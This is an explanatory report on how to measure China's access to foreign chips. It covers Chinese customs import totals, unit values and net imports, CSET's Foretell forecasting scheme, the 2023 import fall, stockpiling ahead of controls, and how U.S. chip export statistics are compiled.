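# Measuring China's access to foreign chips: total imports, U.S. exports and export policy

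## What it means for China to have access to foreign chips

China's access to foreign chips is its ability to obtain integrated circuits of a given kind and quantity from abroad, whether or not anyone in China buys them. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a complete electronic circuit on a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Chinese factories build foreign chips into phones, cars, computers and the servers that train AI models, and China spends more on them than on any other import. In 2025 it imported 591.7 billion chips worth 3,035.5 billion yuan, compared with 2,121.7 billion yuan for crude oil, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. The chips were worth about $425 billion at the year's average exchange rate of 7.1429 yuan to the dollar, given in the Chinese edition, 国家统计局's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报*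 (2026).

The value of China's total chip imports does not by itself show whether access is growing or shrinking. It could rise because foreign governments relaxed their rules, because chips became more expensive, or because Chinese factories won more orders for phones to sell overseas. Ordinary chips make up most of the total, so it could rise even in a year when no advanced AI chip entered the country. Dividing it by the worldwide sales total in SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026), a release from the U.S. chip industry's trade association, would not give China's share of the world market, because Chinese factories send many of the chips they import out again and the same chip can cross more than one border on its way to a buyer.

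### The kinds of chip and the stages of making one

Logic chips carry out instructions and calculations. They range from phone processors to the graphics processors (GPUs) that developers use to train language models. Worldwide sales of logic chips reached $301.9 billion in 2025, up 39.9 percent from 2024, according to DQIndia's *AI drives record chips sales in 2025*. An AI accelerator is a logic chip designed to train or run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H20 and H200, which matter to the dispute between Washington and Beijing far out of proportion to their number.

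Memory chips store data. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off, while NAND flash keeps data without power. An accelerator needs a lot of fast memory beside it, so a country that could buy accelerators but not suitable memory could not build many accelerators of its own. Analog chips process continuous quantities such as voltage, sound and radio signals. Many are cheap and made with old methods, but cars and washing machines do not work without them.

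WSTS, which compiles global chip sales, also lists microprocessors, sensors and discretes as categories in its *Q4 Release 2025* (2026). A discrete is a single component, such as one transistor, so it is a semiconductor but not an integrated circuit. Totals for "semiconductors" can therefore differ from totals for "chips" even when both are correct.

"Advanced" has a narrower meaning in U.S. export rules than in ordinary speech. *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee, gives the thresholds that officials use when they restrict chipmaking tools. Logic chips count as advanced if they are of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer, and DRAM does if its half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) is 18 nanometres or less. For NAND, the threshold is the number of stacked layers of memory cells. Most of the chips in a household appliance are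 far less advanced than these thresholds require.

Making a chip takes three stages, often in different countries. Engineers first design the circuit. A factory, called a fab, then fabricates many copies of it on a silicon wafer. Finally, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into individual chips and encloses, connects and tests each one. Nvidia is a fabless company, meaning it designs and sells chips but pays others to make them. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller, 2025) explains that Intel and Texas Instruments own fabs, largely in the United States, but package chips in places such as Costa Rica, Malaysia, Mexico and the Philippines. A chip designed in the United States can therefore go from an Asian fab to an Asian packaging plant and on to Shenzhen without passing through U.S. customs.

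### Permission, purchase and need

What China may buy, what it does buy and what it needs are separate quantities, and commentators often cite one as evidence of another.

Most chips in world trade need no special approval, but the seller of a controlled chip needs an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular customer. A licence allows a sale but does not show that one took place. In November 2026, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives released records of licences for more than 879,000 AI chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, all intended for China. EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped." The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. In July, the U.S. commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only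 a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

U.S. approval may also not be enough to get foreign chips into China. Beijing approves imports of the H200 case by case, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described a further condition on the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each was understood to have a U.S. license for up to 100,000 units, but most of those units had to stay outside the mainland. So a Chinese company can have U.S. permission to buy foreign chips while its own government limits how many it can use at home.

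Purchases show up mainly in customs records. Officials sort traded goods by customs heading, a four-digit code in the international Harmonized System, and chips fall under heading 8542. The heading describes the article that crosses the border, so in Miller's example an iPhone is counted as a phone, whatever chips are inside it. He estimates that the United States used about $156 billion of chips in 2024, a quarter of world sales, but imported only $40 billion of them as chips. Much of the rest arrived inside finished goods. China imports chips and exports many of them inside phones and computers, so its import total is a poor guide to the chips people in China use.

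Need is the hardest of the three to observe. It covers the chips that Chinese factories and data centres require from any source, including China's own large output. China produced 484.3 billion chips in 2025, up 10.9 percent, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*. That figure counts pieces, and many of China's chips are simple ones, so it does not show that China meets nearly half its needs by value. How well import figures reflect domestic demand is also disputed. *同比大涨35.2%！10月出口继续高位运行* (张, 2026), published in a Chinese business daily, quotes Gao Shiwang, spokesman for the trade chamber that represents China's machinery and electronics exporters, as saying in November 2026 that the surge in chip imports in essence mirrored booming exports and did not fully signal domestic demand.

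Xu Yingming, of the Commerce Ministry's research academy, put more weight on AI. In 人民网's *10月进口增速再超出口，中国市场在买啥？* (2026), a report on the People's Daily website, he named the expansion of AI computing as the main force behind machinery and electronics imports. He said a recovery in processing trade, the import of parts to assemble goods for export, also contributed. Both men may be right, because a server for an AI data centre can itself be an export. But if Gao is right about most of the increase, rising imports largely reflect China's place in world assembly and are weak evidence of how many foreign chips its own economy absorbs.

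### The Foretell scheme

In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a way to track this as part of Foretell, a pilot project that asked volunteers to forecast events in technology and security policy. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) sets out the method and reports that Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. The method is meant for questions that policymakers care about but that are too vague to forecast, because the questions people can forecast precisely are too small to matter much alone. Page, Aiken and Murdick describe a few possible futures, pick out the trends that would lead to each (predictors), and then find observable numbers that stand in for each trend (metrics).

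For chips, CSET chose two predictors, China's access to foreign chips and its access to the foreign equipment that makes chips. It gave the chip predictor three metrics:

- all Chinese chip imports
- U.S. chip exports to China
- changes in chip export policy

It gave the equipment predictor four:

- all Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment
- U.S. exports of that equipment to China
- the percentage of revenue that the five largest equipment makers, all based outside China, earn from Chinese customers
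- changes in equipment export policy

CSET added that the metrics for total imports and U.S. exports together help show changes in the U.S. share of supply. Its equipment metrics also include company revenue, which covers sales to China wherever the seller made the goods. CSET chose no comparable metric for chips, even though many American chips ship from Asia.

The two predictors produce four scenarios, depending on whether foreign governments tighten their controls on chips, on equipment, on both or on neither.

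| Scenario | Foreign chips | Foreign equipment | What CSET expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. China imports chips while indigenizing | Available | Available | Imports stay large for now; home production slowly replaces them |
| II. Chinese chip dependence | Available | Restricted | Plans for advanced fabs stall; China goes on importing, and foreign governments keep their leverage |
| III. China indigenizes chip production | Restricted | Available | Subsidies grow and so does capacity, much of it in older technology |
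| IV. China loses access to advanced chips | Restricted | Restricted | China struggles to make more than older chips; the world's supply chain splits in two |

To judge which way the world was moving, Page and colleagues compared two forecasts for each metric. One simply extended the past trend and the other came from the crowd. They called the gap between them the trend departure, and they divided it by the confidence interval of the trend line so that jumpy and steady series would be comparable:

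trend departure = gap between the crowd's forecast and the projected trend ÷ 95 percent confidence interval of the projection

The same calculation works for past years. Total U.S.-China trade in 2019 was $109 billion below its projected trend, with an interval of $71 billion, for a departure of 1.5. A larger shortfall can produce a smaller departure if the series has recently become erratic, because a big miss is then less surprising. For 2021, the crowd expected a shortfall of $142 billion, but the unusual 2019 result had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9.

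Page and colleagues then averaged the metrics under each predictor. They did not score whole scenarios because they thought a second round of averaging would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of metrics. For chips, weighting is already a problem in the first round. Imports and exports are measured in dollars, but a change in export policy has no natural unit. One new rule may matter more than any change in the dollar totals, yet CSET's chip scheme sets no weight for policy changes.

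### Why the scheme pairs chips with equipment

A country that can buy chipmaking tools may later need fewer foreign chips. Under Scenario I, China's chip imports eventually fall even though no government has refused it anything. Under Scenario IV, its imports of advanced chips fall because foreign governments have cut them off. An analyst who watched only chip imports could confuse these two scenarios, which call for nearly opposite policies. Steady imports can also be misread. Under Scenario II, they are a sign of dependence, since China has no alternative to foreign chips.

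Equipment is a bottleneck. McGuire told the subcommittee in November 2025 that it accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, and that five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market. Three are American (Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research), one is Dutch (ASML) and one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron). Chinese toolmakers had 14 percent of their home market in 2023. McGuire judges that a fab equipped only with Chinese tools could probably make 90-nanometre chips, a technology that first reached the market in 2004. He argues for tighter controls on equipment, and his estimates serve that case, but CSET had also taken China's dependence on foreign equipment as its starting point five years earlier.

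SEMI (2026), the equipment makers' association, put worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment at $135.1 billion in 2025, about a sixth of what the world spent on semiconductors. But equipment keeps producing chips for years after it is bought, so equipment imports can help predict future chip imports in a way that current chip imports cannot. They are less useful for predicting imports of the most advanced chips, since CSET gave Chinese firms only a small chance of building fabs for those, even with foreign tools.

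China's situation in 2026 seems to fit two of the scheme's four scenarios. According to 人民网, chip imports rose 58 percent in the first ten months and imports of 13 main types of chipmaking equipment rose 50.6 percent in the first nine, which looks like Scenario I. But the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips and tools since 2022, which looks like Scenario IV. Both readings are defensible if China has wide access to ordinary chips and narrow, unreliable access to advanced ones. The scheme can't represent that difference because it treats "foreign chips" as one good.

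### What a good indicator must do

A measure of access must be timely. China's customs administration published its January-October trade figures on 10 November 2026, so monthly import totals are among the quickest measures. Later that month the House committee released U.S. licence records that ended in May, and policy can change again during a gap that long.

A measure of access must also cover the right chips. The chips China imported in 2025 cost about 72 cents each on average. Even if all 879,000 licensed AI chips had arrived that year, they would have added about 1.5 chips to every million imported, too few to notice in a count of all chips. Some would not be recorded as chip imports at all, because they would enter China inside servers.

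The hardest requirement is to separate supply from demand. Imports may fall because a foreign government blocked sales, because Chinese buyers found a domestic supplier, or because they wanted fewer chips. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced in November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips to China, but she gave no reason. The reason cannot be determined from revenue figures.

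Comparing changes in the value and price of China's chip imports can help show whether China is getting more chips or only paying more for them. For example, the dollar value of China's own chip exports rose 137.1 percent in the year to October 2026, but Wen Bin, chief economist of China Minsheng Bank, cited an estimate in 张's report that their price had risen 143 percent, which would leave the quantity slightly down. To learn why imports changed, an analyst still needs evidence from outside the customs data, such as a refused licence or a chip order that a Chinese ministry told a company to cancel.

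## China's total chip imports

China's General Administration of Customs calculates its chip total from the declarations that importers file when goods arrive. Each declaration gives a product code, a quantity, a value and a country of origin. Officials add up the declarations under heading 8542 and publish the number of chips and their total value within about two weeks of the end of each month. Longer codes under the same heading separate memory chips, processors and controllers, amplifiers, and a large group of other circuits.

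China has followed United Nations concepts for trade statistics since 1980, according to data notes from CME Group (2025), an American derivatives exchange. The figures cover the mainland but not Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan, so chips trucked from Shenzhen to Hong Kong count as exports. Under the UN concepts, a good counts as an import when it enters the country and adds to its stock of goods, regardless of who owns it. Customs therefore records an import when a South Korean memory maker sends chips to its own packaging plant in China, even though no one in China has bought them.

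China's customs agency publishes trade figures in both yuan and dollars. In the first ten months of 2026, China's exports of all goods rose 22.7 percent in dollars but only 17.6 percent in yuan, 张 reported, because the yuan had gained value. 人民网 reported a 58 percent rise in chip imports in yuan for the same months, which would be about 65 percent in dollars at the same exchange rates.

### The record since 2018

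The table gives the customs administration's totals for each year. The 2026 figures come from Aliyeva's *China has sharply boosted chip imports*. The last column is the unit value, which is the total value divided by the number of chips.

| Period | Chips (billion) | Value ($ billion) | Unit value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 417.6 | 312 | $0.75 |
| 2019 | 445.1 | 306 | $0.69 |
| 2020 | 543.5 | 350 | $0.64 |
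| 2021 | 635.5 | 433 | $0.68 |
| 2022 | 538.4 | 416 | $0.77 |
| 2023 | 479.6 | 349 | $0.73 |
| 2024 | 549.2 | 386 | $0.70 |
| 2025 | 591.7 | 425 | $0.72 |
| January–May 2026 | 251.0 | 238 | $0.95 |

The number of chips China imported peaked in 2021. China imported 7 percent fewer chips in 2025 than in 2021 but paid only 2 percent less for them. In some years, the number of chips and the amount spent changed quite differently. In 2019 China bought 7 percent more chips for 2 percent less money, and in 2022 the number fell 15 percent while spending fell 4 percent. A claim about "chip imports" in those years is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which measure it uses.

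The unit value stayed between 64 and 77 cents for eight years, then jumped to 95 cents in the first five months of 2026. The 2026 totals therefore require more careful interpretation than the earlier ones.

### How much of the 2026 rise is price

From January to May 2026 the value of chip imports rose 52.1 percent and the number of chips rose 8.5 percent. The growth in value is the growth in quantity multiplied by the growth in unit value, so dividing one by the other gives the price side:

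1.521 ÷ 1.085 = 1.40

The average imported chip cost about 40 percent more than a year earlier. In the same months of 2025, China bought about 231 billion chips for about $157 billion, or 68 cents each. If the average cost per chip had stayed the same, the extra 20 billion chips bought in 2026 would have added $13 billion to the bill. The bill grew by $82 billion, so the higher average cost accounts for about five-sixths of the increase.

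The average price per chip kept rising through the spring. Andaman Partners, an advisory firm, put imports for January to April at $182 billion, which works out to about 90 cents a chip. By Aliyeva's figures, China imported 49.69 billion chips for $56.58 billion in May alone, or $1.14 a chip. 中财网's *AI出口贡献近四成增长 芯片涨价驱动但明年趋缓* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial site, reported that by October average import prices for chips, crude oil and natural gas had generally risen more than 46 percent from a year earlier, while volumes had barely changed.

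A unit value can also rise without any chip becoming more expensive. If factories buy fewer ten-cent power chips and the same number of five-dollar memory chips, the average goes up. Looking at each type separately helps distinguish a change in mix from a change in price. 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室's *中国芯片产品贸易月度监测报告* (2026), a monthly report from a laboratory at Beijing's University of International Business and Economics, separates the customs data by chip type. The table uses its figures for January to March 2026, in billions of dollars.

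| Type of chip | Imports | Change on year | Exports | Change on year | Imports minus exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 55.7 | +173.1% | 46.0 | +174.2% | 9.7 |
| Processors and controllers | 46.7 | +3.7% | 16.1 | +4.9% | 30.6 |
| Other circuits | 23.1 | +13.5% | 9.3 | +18.4% | 13.7 |
| Amplifiers | 2.6 | +2.2% | 1.1 | +24.7% | 1.5 |
| Total, including parts | 128.2 | +45.0% | 72.6 | +77.3% | 55.6 |

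Total imports were about $40 billion higher than in the first quarter of 2025, and memory made up about $35 billion of the increase. Imports of all other chips grew by less than 7 percent.

Chinese factories are very unlikely to have suddenly needed almost three times as much memory. Tom's Hardware's *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* traces the change to the three big memory makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. They moved DRAM production lines to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI accelerator, and began to phase out DDR4, an older type that many ordinary products still use. With less conventional memory on the market, its price rose sharply from late 2025. So the AI boom raised China's import bill by making non-AI chips more expensive, such as the memory in televisions and mid-priced phones.

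This is a problem when the dollar total is used to measure access. *2026年上半年度TMT之科技行业研究*, a study by 崔 and 张 for the Chinese rating agency Dagong, found that expensive memory was cutting the profits of consumer-electronics makers and holding down their shipments. An index based on import value would have shown a large improvement in China's access to foreign chips in the same months that those companies were struggling to afford them.

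### Why an average near one dollar says nothing about advanced chips

The average price is 95 cents because China imports so many cheap chips. It would stay low even if China were also buying many advanced ones, so it doesn't show that China buys only cheap chips.

A country can lose all of its advanced chip imports without any change in the total value or average price of the chips it imports. Suppose it imports 10 billion ordinary chips at $0.95 each, for $9.5 billion, and 100,000 AI accelerators at $20,000 each, for another $2 billion. The total is $11.5 billion, and the average price is $1.15. The next year, a foreign government blocks every accelerator, and a memory shortage raises the price of the ordinary chips by 21 percent. The total is still $11.5 billion, and the average is still $1.15.

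The split by type does not solve this. The "processors and controllers" category includes both data-centre processors and rice-cooker controllers, and the data exclude accelerators that arrive on circuit boards or in servers.

### What the total counts twice

According to Tom's Hardware, a meaningful share of China's chip exports comes from processing trade, in which plants import chips, package or test them, and ship them abroad. If a bare chip arrives worth $2.00 and leaves, packaged, worth $2.50, customs adds $2.00 to imports and $2.50 to exports, even though no one in China has used the chip.

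Now suppose a distributor in Hong Kong buys the packaged chip and sells it to a phone factory in Dongguan for $2.60. Customs records a second import, so the import total includes $4.60 for a single chip.

China sent $31.9 billion of chips to Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, 44 percent of its chip exports, according to the Digital Economy Laboratory at the University of International Business and Economics (对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室). Hong Kong has few factories that could use so many chips. It is a trading and warehousing centre, and traders there sell to the mainland as well as to the rest of the world. Yet Hong Kong is not among the ten largest sources of China's chip imports, because Chinese customs classifies imports by where a chip was made, not where it was last shipped from.

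The monitor's list of import sources also suggests roughly how many chips leave China and return. The ten largest sources supplied $110.7 billion of the $128.2 billion, and the tenth, Malaysia, supplied only $0.8 billion. Other members of the European Union and of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, add about $1 billion, which leaves $16.5 billion. Countries that sell China less than Malaysia does could account for the rest only if there were more than twenty of them, each selling nearly as much as Malaysia, and there aren't that many chip exporters. Most likely, the list leaves out China itself. When Chinese-made goods come back from abroad, customs records them as imports of Chinese origin. If these goods fill the gap, about one-eighth of China's spending on chip imports that quarter went to chips that had already been in China.

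### What the total misses

The total leaves out chips inside finished products. This omission is modest in most years, because China mainly exports electronics, but it is growing in 2026. Over the first ten months, imports of computers and their parts rose 126.2 percent, according to 人民网, more than twice as fast as imports of chips themselves. 第一财经's *海关总署：前三季度我国进口存储部件增长1.5倍* (2026) reports a similar gap for the first nine months, citing Wang Jun, a vice-minister at the customs administration. Imports of storage components grew by 150 percent and those of integrated circuits by 56.6 percent. Memory prices will again account for part of that gap, but the faster growth is in goods whose chips the total doesn't count.

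Chinese customs data leave out chips that Chinese companies buy and use abroad, which never enter China, and smuggled chips, which enter without an honest declaration. These omissions matter for AI chips but not much for ordinary chips, which are cheap and available to anyone.

### Net imports

Subtracting exports from imports removes most of the double counting. In the Dongguan example, the two imports total $4.60 and the export is $2.50, which leaves $2.10 for a chip that someone in China now has. The subtraction only works if both figures cover the same months. This is easy to get wrong for 2026, because news reports gave imports for January to May and exports for January to June.

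For January to March 2026 the calculation is:

$128.2 billion − $72.6 billion = $55.6 billion

A year earlier, net imports were about $47.5 billion. Gross imports had grown 45 percent and net imports 17 percent. TrendForce's *China IC Exports Hit 304.7B Yuan in Jan–Feb 2026, Up Nearly 70%* (2026) gives both the value and the number of chips traded in January and February, so net imports can also be calculated in chips. China imported 91.0 billion chips and exported 52.5 billion, for net imports of 38.5 billion. That is only about 3 percent more than in the first two months of 2025, although the net value in yuan was about 11 percent higher.

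China's gross chip imports were already growing faster than its net imports in 2025. From January to July, China imported $229.1 billion of chips and exported $108.6 billion, according to an earlier edition of the same university monitor, 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室's *中国芯片产品贸易月度监测报告* (2025). Imports were up 8 percent from 2024, while net imports, at $120.5 billion, were down about 1 percent.

Net imports still overstate how many foreign chips people in China use, because they subtract only chips exported on their own, not those exported inside products such as laptops. Guangdong, the province around Shenzhen where factories build phones and computers for much of the world, imported $54.0 billion of chips in the first quarter of 2026 and exported $16.7 billion. It accounted for two-thirds of the country's net imports. It is unknown how many of those chips stayed in China, but in the first half of the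 year China exported $138.08 billion of computers and computer parts, not counting phones. Net imports are also slightly inflated because import values include freight and insurance to the Chinese border and export values do not.

### Chip exports that doubled in value

Tom's Hardware reported that China exported 179.44 billion chips for $177.28 billion in the first half of 2026, over 96 percent more by value than a year before. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) put the increase over the first ten months at 101.9 percent. Chinese officials presented this growth as a manufacturing success. Falling net imports would be a good sign of falling dependence if exports were catching up with imports simply because China had learned to make more chips.

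In the first quarter of 2025 China exported 46 cents of chips for every dollar it imported, and a year later it exported 57 cents. The ratio rose because memory, which China both imports and exports heavily, became so much more expensive that it now dominates the trade. Taken separately, the ratios for memory and for processors and controllers hardly changed. For each dollar of memory it imported, China exported 82 cents of memory in early 2025 and 83 cents in early 2026. For processors and controllers, the figure was 34 cents in both years.

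October was the most extreme case, with China's chip exports reaching $39.59 billion, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). That was more than twice as much as a year earlier, but the number of chips exported fell 2.4 percent, according to 中财网. Minsheng Bank economist Wen Bin said in 张's report that high prices had begun to hold back demand.

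A large part of China's chip exports comes from foreign-owned plants in China, and those plants' output is little evidence of whether Chinese companies could do without foreign suppliers. Shaanxi province, whose chip industry is centred on Samsung's flash-memory plant in Xi'an, exported $10.9 billion of chips in the first quarter, up 173 percent. Anhui and Hubei, where the leading Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC are based, exported $4.7 billion between them. Their exports grew faster than Shaanxi's, by 272 and 232 percent, so Chinese companies also gained from the boom.

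Export volumes did grow, by 13.7 percent in January and February. TrendForce cites a Chinese technology column that attributes this to fabs for older types of chip, which now make enough to supply the home market and sell abroad. But the export figures don't support the claim that China became nearly twice as good at making chips in a year.

### The fall of 2023

The increases described so far had little to do with access. The most interesting test of whether total imports reflect access is 2023, when they fell. In the first quarter, China imported 108.2 billion chips, 22.9 percent fewer than a year earlier, and their value fell 26.7 percent to $78.5 billion, according to Chinese customs data. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022.

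Many people linked the fall in China's chip imports to export controls. In its headline, TelecomLead's *China's Semiconductor Imports Drop 14.6% in Nine Months* attributed the decline through September 2023 to the controls. China imported 355.9 billion chips in those nine months, down from 416.7 billion in the same months of 2022, and their value fell 19.8 percent to $252.9 billion.

China's chip imports had already fallen substantially before the October 2022 controls, so the controls don't explain the decline very well. Imports averaged 53 billion chips a month in 2021 and about 46 billion a month in the first nine months of 2022. They kept falling in 2023.

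The export rules don't explain the size of the drop either. Over those nine months of 2023, China imported about 61 billion fewer chips and spent about $62 billion less. Nvidia, by far the largest seller of the chips that the rules targeted, had worldwide revenue of about $27 billion from all its products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023. Even if China had stopped buying from Nvidia altogether, that would have accounted for less than half the drop in value and a negligible share of the drop in the number of chips.

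A slump in the world market explains much more. SIA reported worldwide sales of $119.5 billion in the first quarter of 2023, down 21.3 percent from a year earlier. People had bought phones and laptops during the pandemic and did not need new ones, while manufacturers still had chips they had ordered during the 2021 shortage. Memory prices collapsed. South Korea's total chip exports fell by more than a third in each of the first three months of the year.

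Chip sales fell more in China than in any other region, according to SIA's regional figures. These are the nearest thing to a comparison between China and other buyers, though they record where chipmakers' customers took delivery, not what crossed a border. In March 2023, sales were down by about a third in China, more than a fifth in the rest of Asia outside Japan, and about a sixth in the Americas. They had barely changed in Europe and Japan. But Europe and Japan buy a lot of chips for cars and factory machines, which were still selling well, while China's assembly plants buy chips for phones and computers, which were not. The rest of Asia, whose industries are most similar to China's, also had the most similar fall.

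China's imports still fell more than world chip sales in 2023, by about 16 percent compared with about 8 percent. The shrinking Chinese market helped pull down the world total, so the difference between China and the rest of the world was wider than those figures suggest. Stocks left over from the shortage probably explain some of it, since the number of chips China imported peaked in 2021 and companies with full warehouses order less. Electronics assembly was also moving to Vietnam and India, which shifts chip imports there too. U.S. controls may explain part of the rest, especially if Chinese firms avoided American suppliers they no longer trusted, but the customs data are not enough to determine how much.

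The recovery in China's chip imports is also evidence against the controls as the main cause of the fall. If they had been, imports should not have recovered within a year while the controls remained in place. In the last quarter of 2023 China imported about 124 billion chips, slightly more than a year earlier, even though the United States had tightened its rules again in October 2023. Worldwide chip sales returned to growth in the same quarter. In 2024 the number of chips China imported rose 15 percent.

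### Did Chinese chips replace foreign ones?

Substitution of domestic chips for imports could have played only a small part in the 2023 fall in imports. China's own output fell by about a tenth in 2022, when imports began to drop, because its fabs were suffering from the same slump. If China had been replacing imports, its output would have risen. In the first nine months of 2023, domestic output was still slightly lower than a year earlier. It finished the year up about 7 percent, or some 27 billion chips, while imports fell by about 59 billion.

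The case for substitution is stronger after that. Chinese output rose 24.8 percent in the first ten months of 2024, according to The Star's *Chip war* (2024). In the first half of 2026 it rose 23.1 percent from a year earlier to 279.8 billion chips, according to TV BRICS, a news network, citing the National Bureau of Statistics. The number of imported chips grew much more slowly. The contrast is clearer between 2021 and 2025, when Chinese output rose by about a third while the number of imported chips fell 7 percent.

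This evidence has two weaknesses. Output includes chips from foreign-owned plants, so higher output does not always mean more chips from Chinese suppliers. Much of the new output is also exported. Chip exports in the first half of 2026 equalled 64 percent of domestic output by number, although many of the exported chips were foreign chips that China had only packaged. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes that chip exports passed 1 trillion yuan for the first time in 2024, but imports were still twice as large and were rising again after a dip in 2023. China can make many more chips and still import as many as before if its new fabs make types it could already supply.

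### Stockpiling before new controls

Export controls can also make imports rise. When Chinese companies expect a ban, they buy as many chips as they can before it takes effect, so imports go up just as their access is about to shrink. A surge before the deadline, followed by a trough as buyers use up their stocks, is a sign of stockpiling rather than wider access.

China's chip imports in September 2020 appear to show stockpiling ahead of a U.S. rule that was due to cut off the phone and network company Huawei in the middle of that month. CnTechPost's *China imports 53.72 billion ICs in Sept, hitting another record high* (2020) reports that China imported 53.72 billion chips, breaking the record of 46.9 billion set in July. The chips averaged about 4.78 yuan each, compared with 4.56 yuan over the first nine months of the year, as one would expect if someone was hoarding phone processors.

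No trough followed, as imports averaged about 52 billion chips a month in the last quarter of 2020 and 53 billion a month in 2021. Huawei did buy ahead of the deadline, and the September figure includes its purchases. But orders from other buyers rose much more at the same time, as people working from home bought electronics and manufacturers everywhere began to worry about shortages. The closest thing to a trough was the long decline of 2022 and 2023, when the whole industry ran down its stocks.

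The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2024. The Star reported in December that chip imports had grown ahead of tighter U.S. restrictions. That month, the United States added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List, its list of organisations that can receive controlled goods only under licence. Again, some of the increase was surely precautionary. But the average price of an imported chip fell that year, which would be unexpected if buyers were rushing to secure the advanced chips most at risk. China's chip exports rose 18.8 percent by value in the first eleven months, so part of the increase in imports was re-exported. In the first seven months of 2025, with the new restrictions in force, imports rose another 8 percent.

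Stockpiling is much easier to see in narrower data than in total chip imports. Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions* reports that China's imports of chipmaking tools rose 80 percent in October 2023, to $4.3 billion, as Chinese firms tried to buy before new limits took effect on lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto a wafer. Few companies sell lithography machines and each one is expensive, so a few dozen early deliveries can noticeably raise the monthly figure, whereas a few hundred thousand chips bought early barely change a monthly total of 50 billion.

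### Lost access or localisation

When Chinese chip imports grow slowly or fall, some people conclude that foreign controls are working, and others conclude that China no longer needs the chips. Both groups can cite trade data to support their view.

The 2025 figures support the view that China has lost access to foreign chips. Worldwide chip sales rose 25.6 percent in 2025, while China's chip imports rose 10.7 percent in yuan, according to CEIC, a data company. The boom was strongest in logic chips, and China seems to have missed most of it. In the first quarter of 2026, its imports of processors and controllers rose only 3.7 percent. They would probably have risen more if Chinese companies had been free to buy the processors that American companies were buying.

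The weakness of the argument is that the line might have been flat even without the controls. It excludes accelerators that arrive in servers, and the ordinary phone and computer processors it includes were going to manufacturers whose shipments were under pressure from memory prices. The gap with world sales also closed in 2026, when memory replaced logic as the main source of growth in China's import bill. Chinese imports rose 45 percent in dollars in the first quarter. Worldwide sales were up 46.1 percent in January, according to figures in TrendForce's report. No easing of the controls would explain this recovery.

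The evidence for localisation is strongest for older types of chip. According to a technology column cited by TrendForce, China makes close to 45 percent of the older chips it uses, and the government's target for 2026 is 55 percent. The estimate is a commentator's and deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the official output figures, the 7 percent fall in the number of imported chips since 2021 and the flat net imports of 2025. The customs data provide no comparable evidence for advanced chips, because the import total would be the same whether China was making its own or going without.

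Testing whether Chinese suppliers are replacing foreign ones or buyers have lost access requires comparing imports and exports of the same type of chip over time. Imports should stagnate in both cases, but exports should grow much only in the first, because in the second China has no supply of its own to sell. In the first quarter of 2026, amplifiers fitted the first pattern. Imports rose 2.2 percent, exports rose 24.7 percent, and net imports fell by about a tenth to $1.5 billion. Processors and controllers came closer to the second, with imports up 3.7 percent and exports up 4.9 percent, though weak demand for phones and computers would produce the same numbers. Amplifiers, a mature analog product, make up about 2 percent of China's chip imports, while processors and controllers make up 36 percent.

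## U.S. chip exports to China

CSET's second measure counts the chips exported from the United States to China. In 2024 American customs recorded $8.7 billion of chip exports to the mainland, while Chinese customs recorded $386 billion of chip imports from all countries. Washington writes the rules that matter most for advanced chips, but most of the chips those rules target ship from Asia, so American export records are a limited guide to the rules' effects. The records mainly reflect the output of factories in Oregon, New Mexico, Texas and California.

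### How a shipment becomes a statistic

Suppose a chipmaker in Oregon sells 1,000 server processors to a computer maker in Shanghai for $600 each. Before the processors leave the country, the chipmaker or its freight agent files an electronic declaration with the U.S. government. It names the exporter and the recipient and gives the quantity, the value and a ten-digit product code from a list called Schedule B. The first six digits of the code follow the international Harmonized System, and for these processors they are 8542.31. U.S. Customs and Border Protection collects the declarations, and the Census Bureau adds up the figures in them.

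An export's value is its price at the American port or airport, including the cost of getting it there, according to the notes to the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services* (2026). If trucking and insurance to the airport cost $500 for a $600,000 shipment, the export is recorded as $600,500. The air freight to Shanghai is not included.

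The exporter also declares the country of final destination, as far as it knows on the day of export. If a distributor in Hong Kong buys the processors and hasn't said where it will sell them, the exporter declares Hong Kong. The data still count the chips as exports to Hong Kong even if they move on to Shenzhen a week later.

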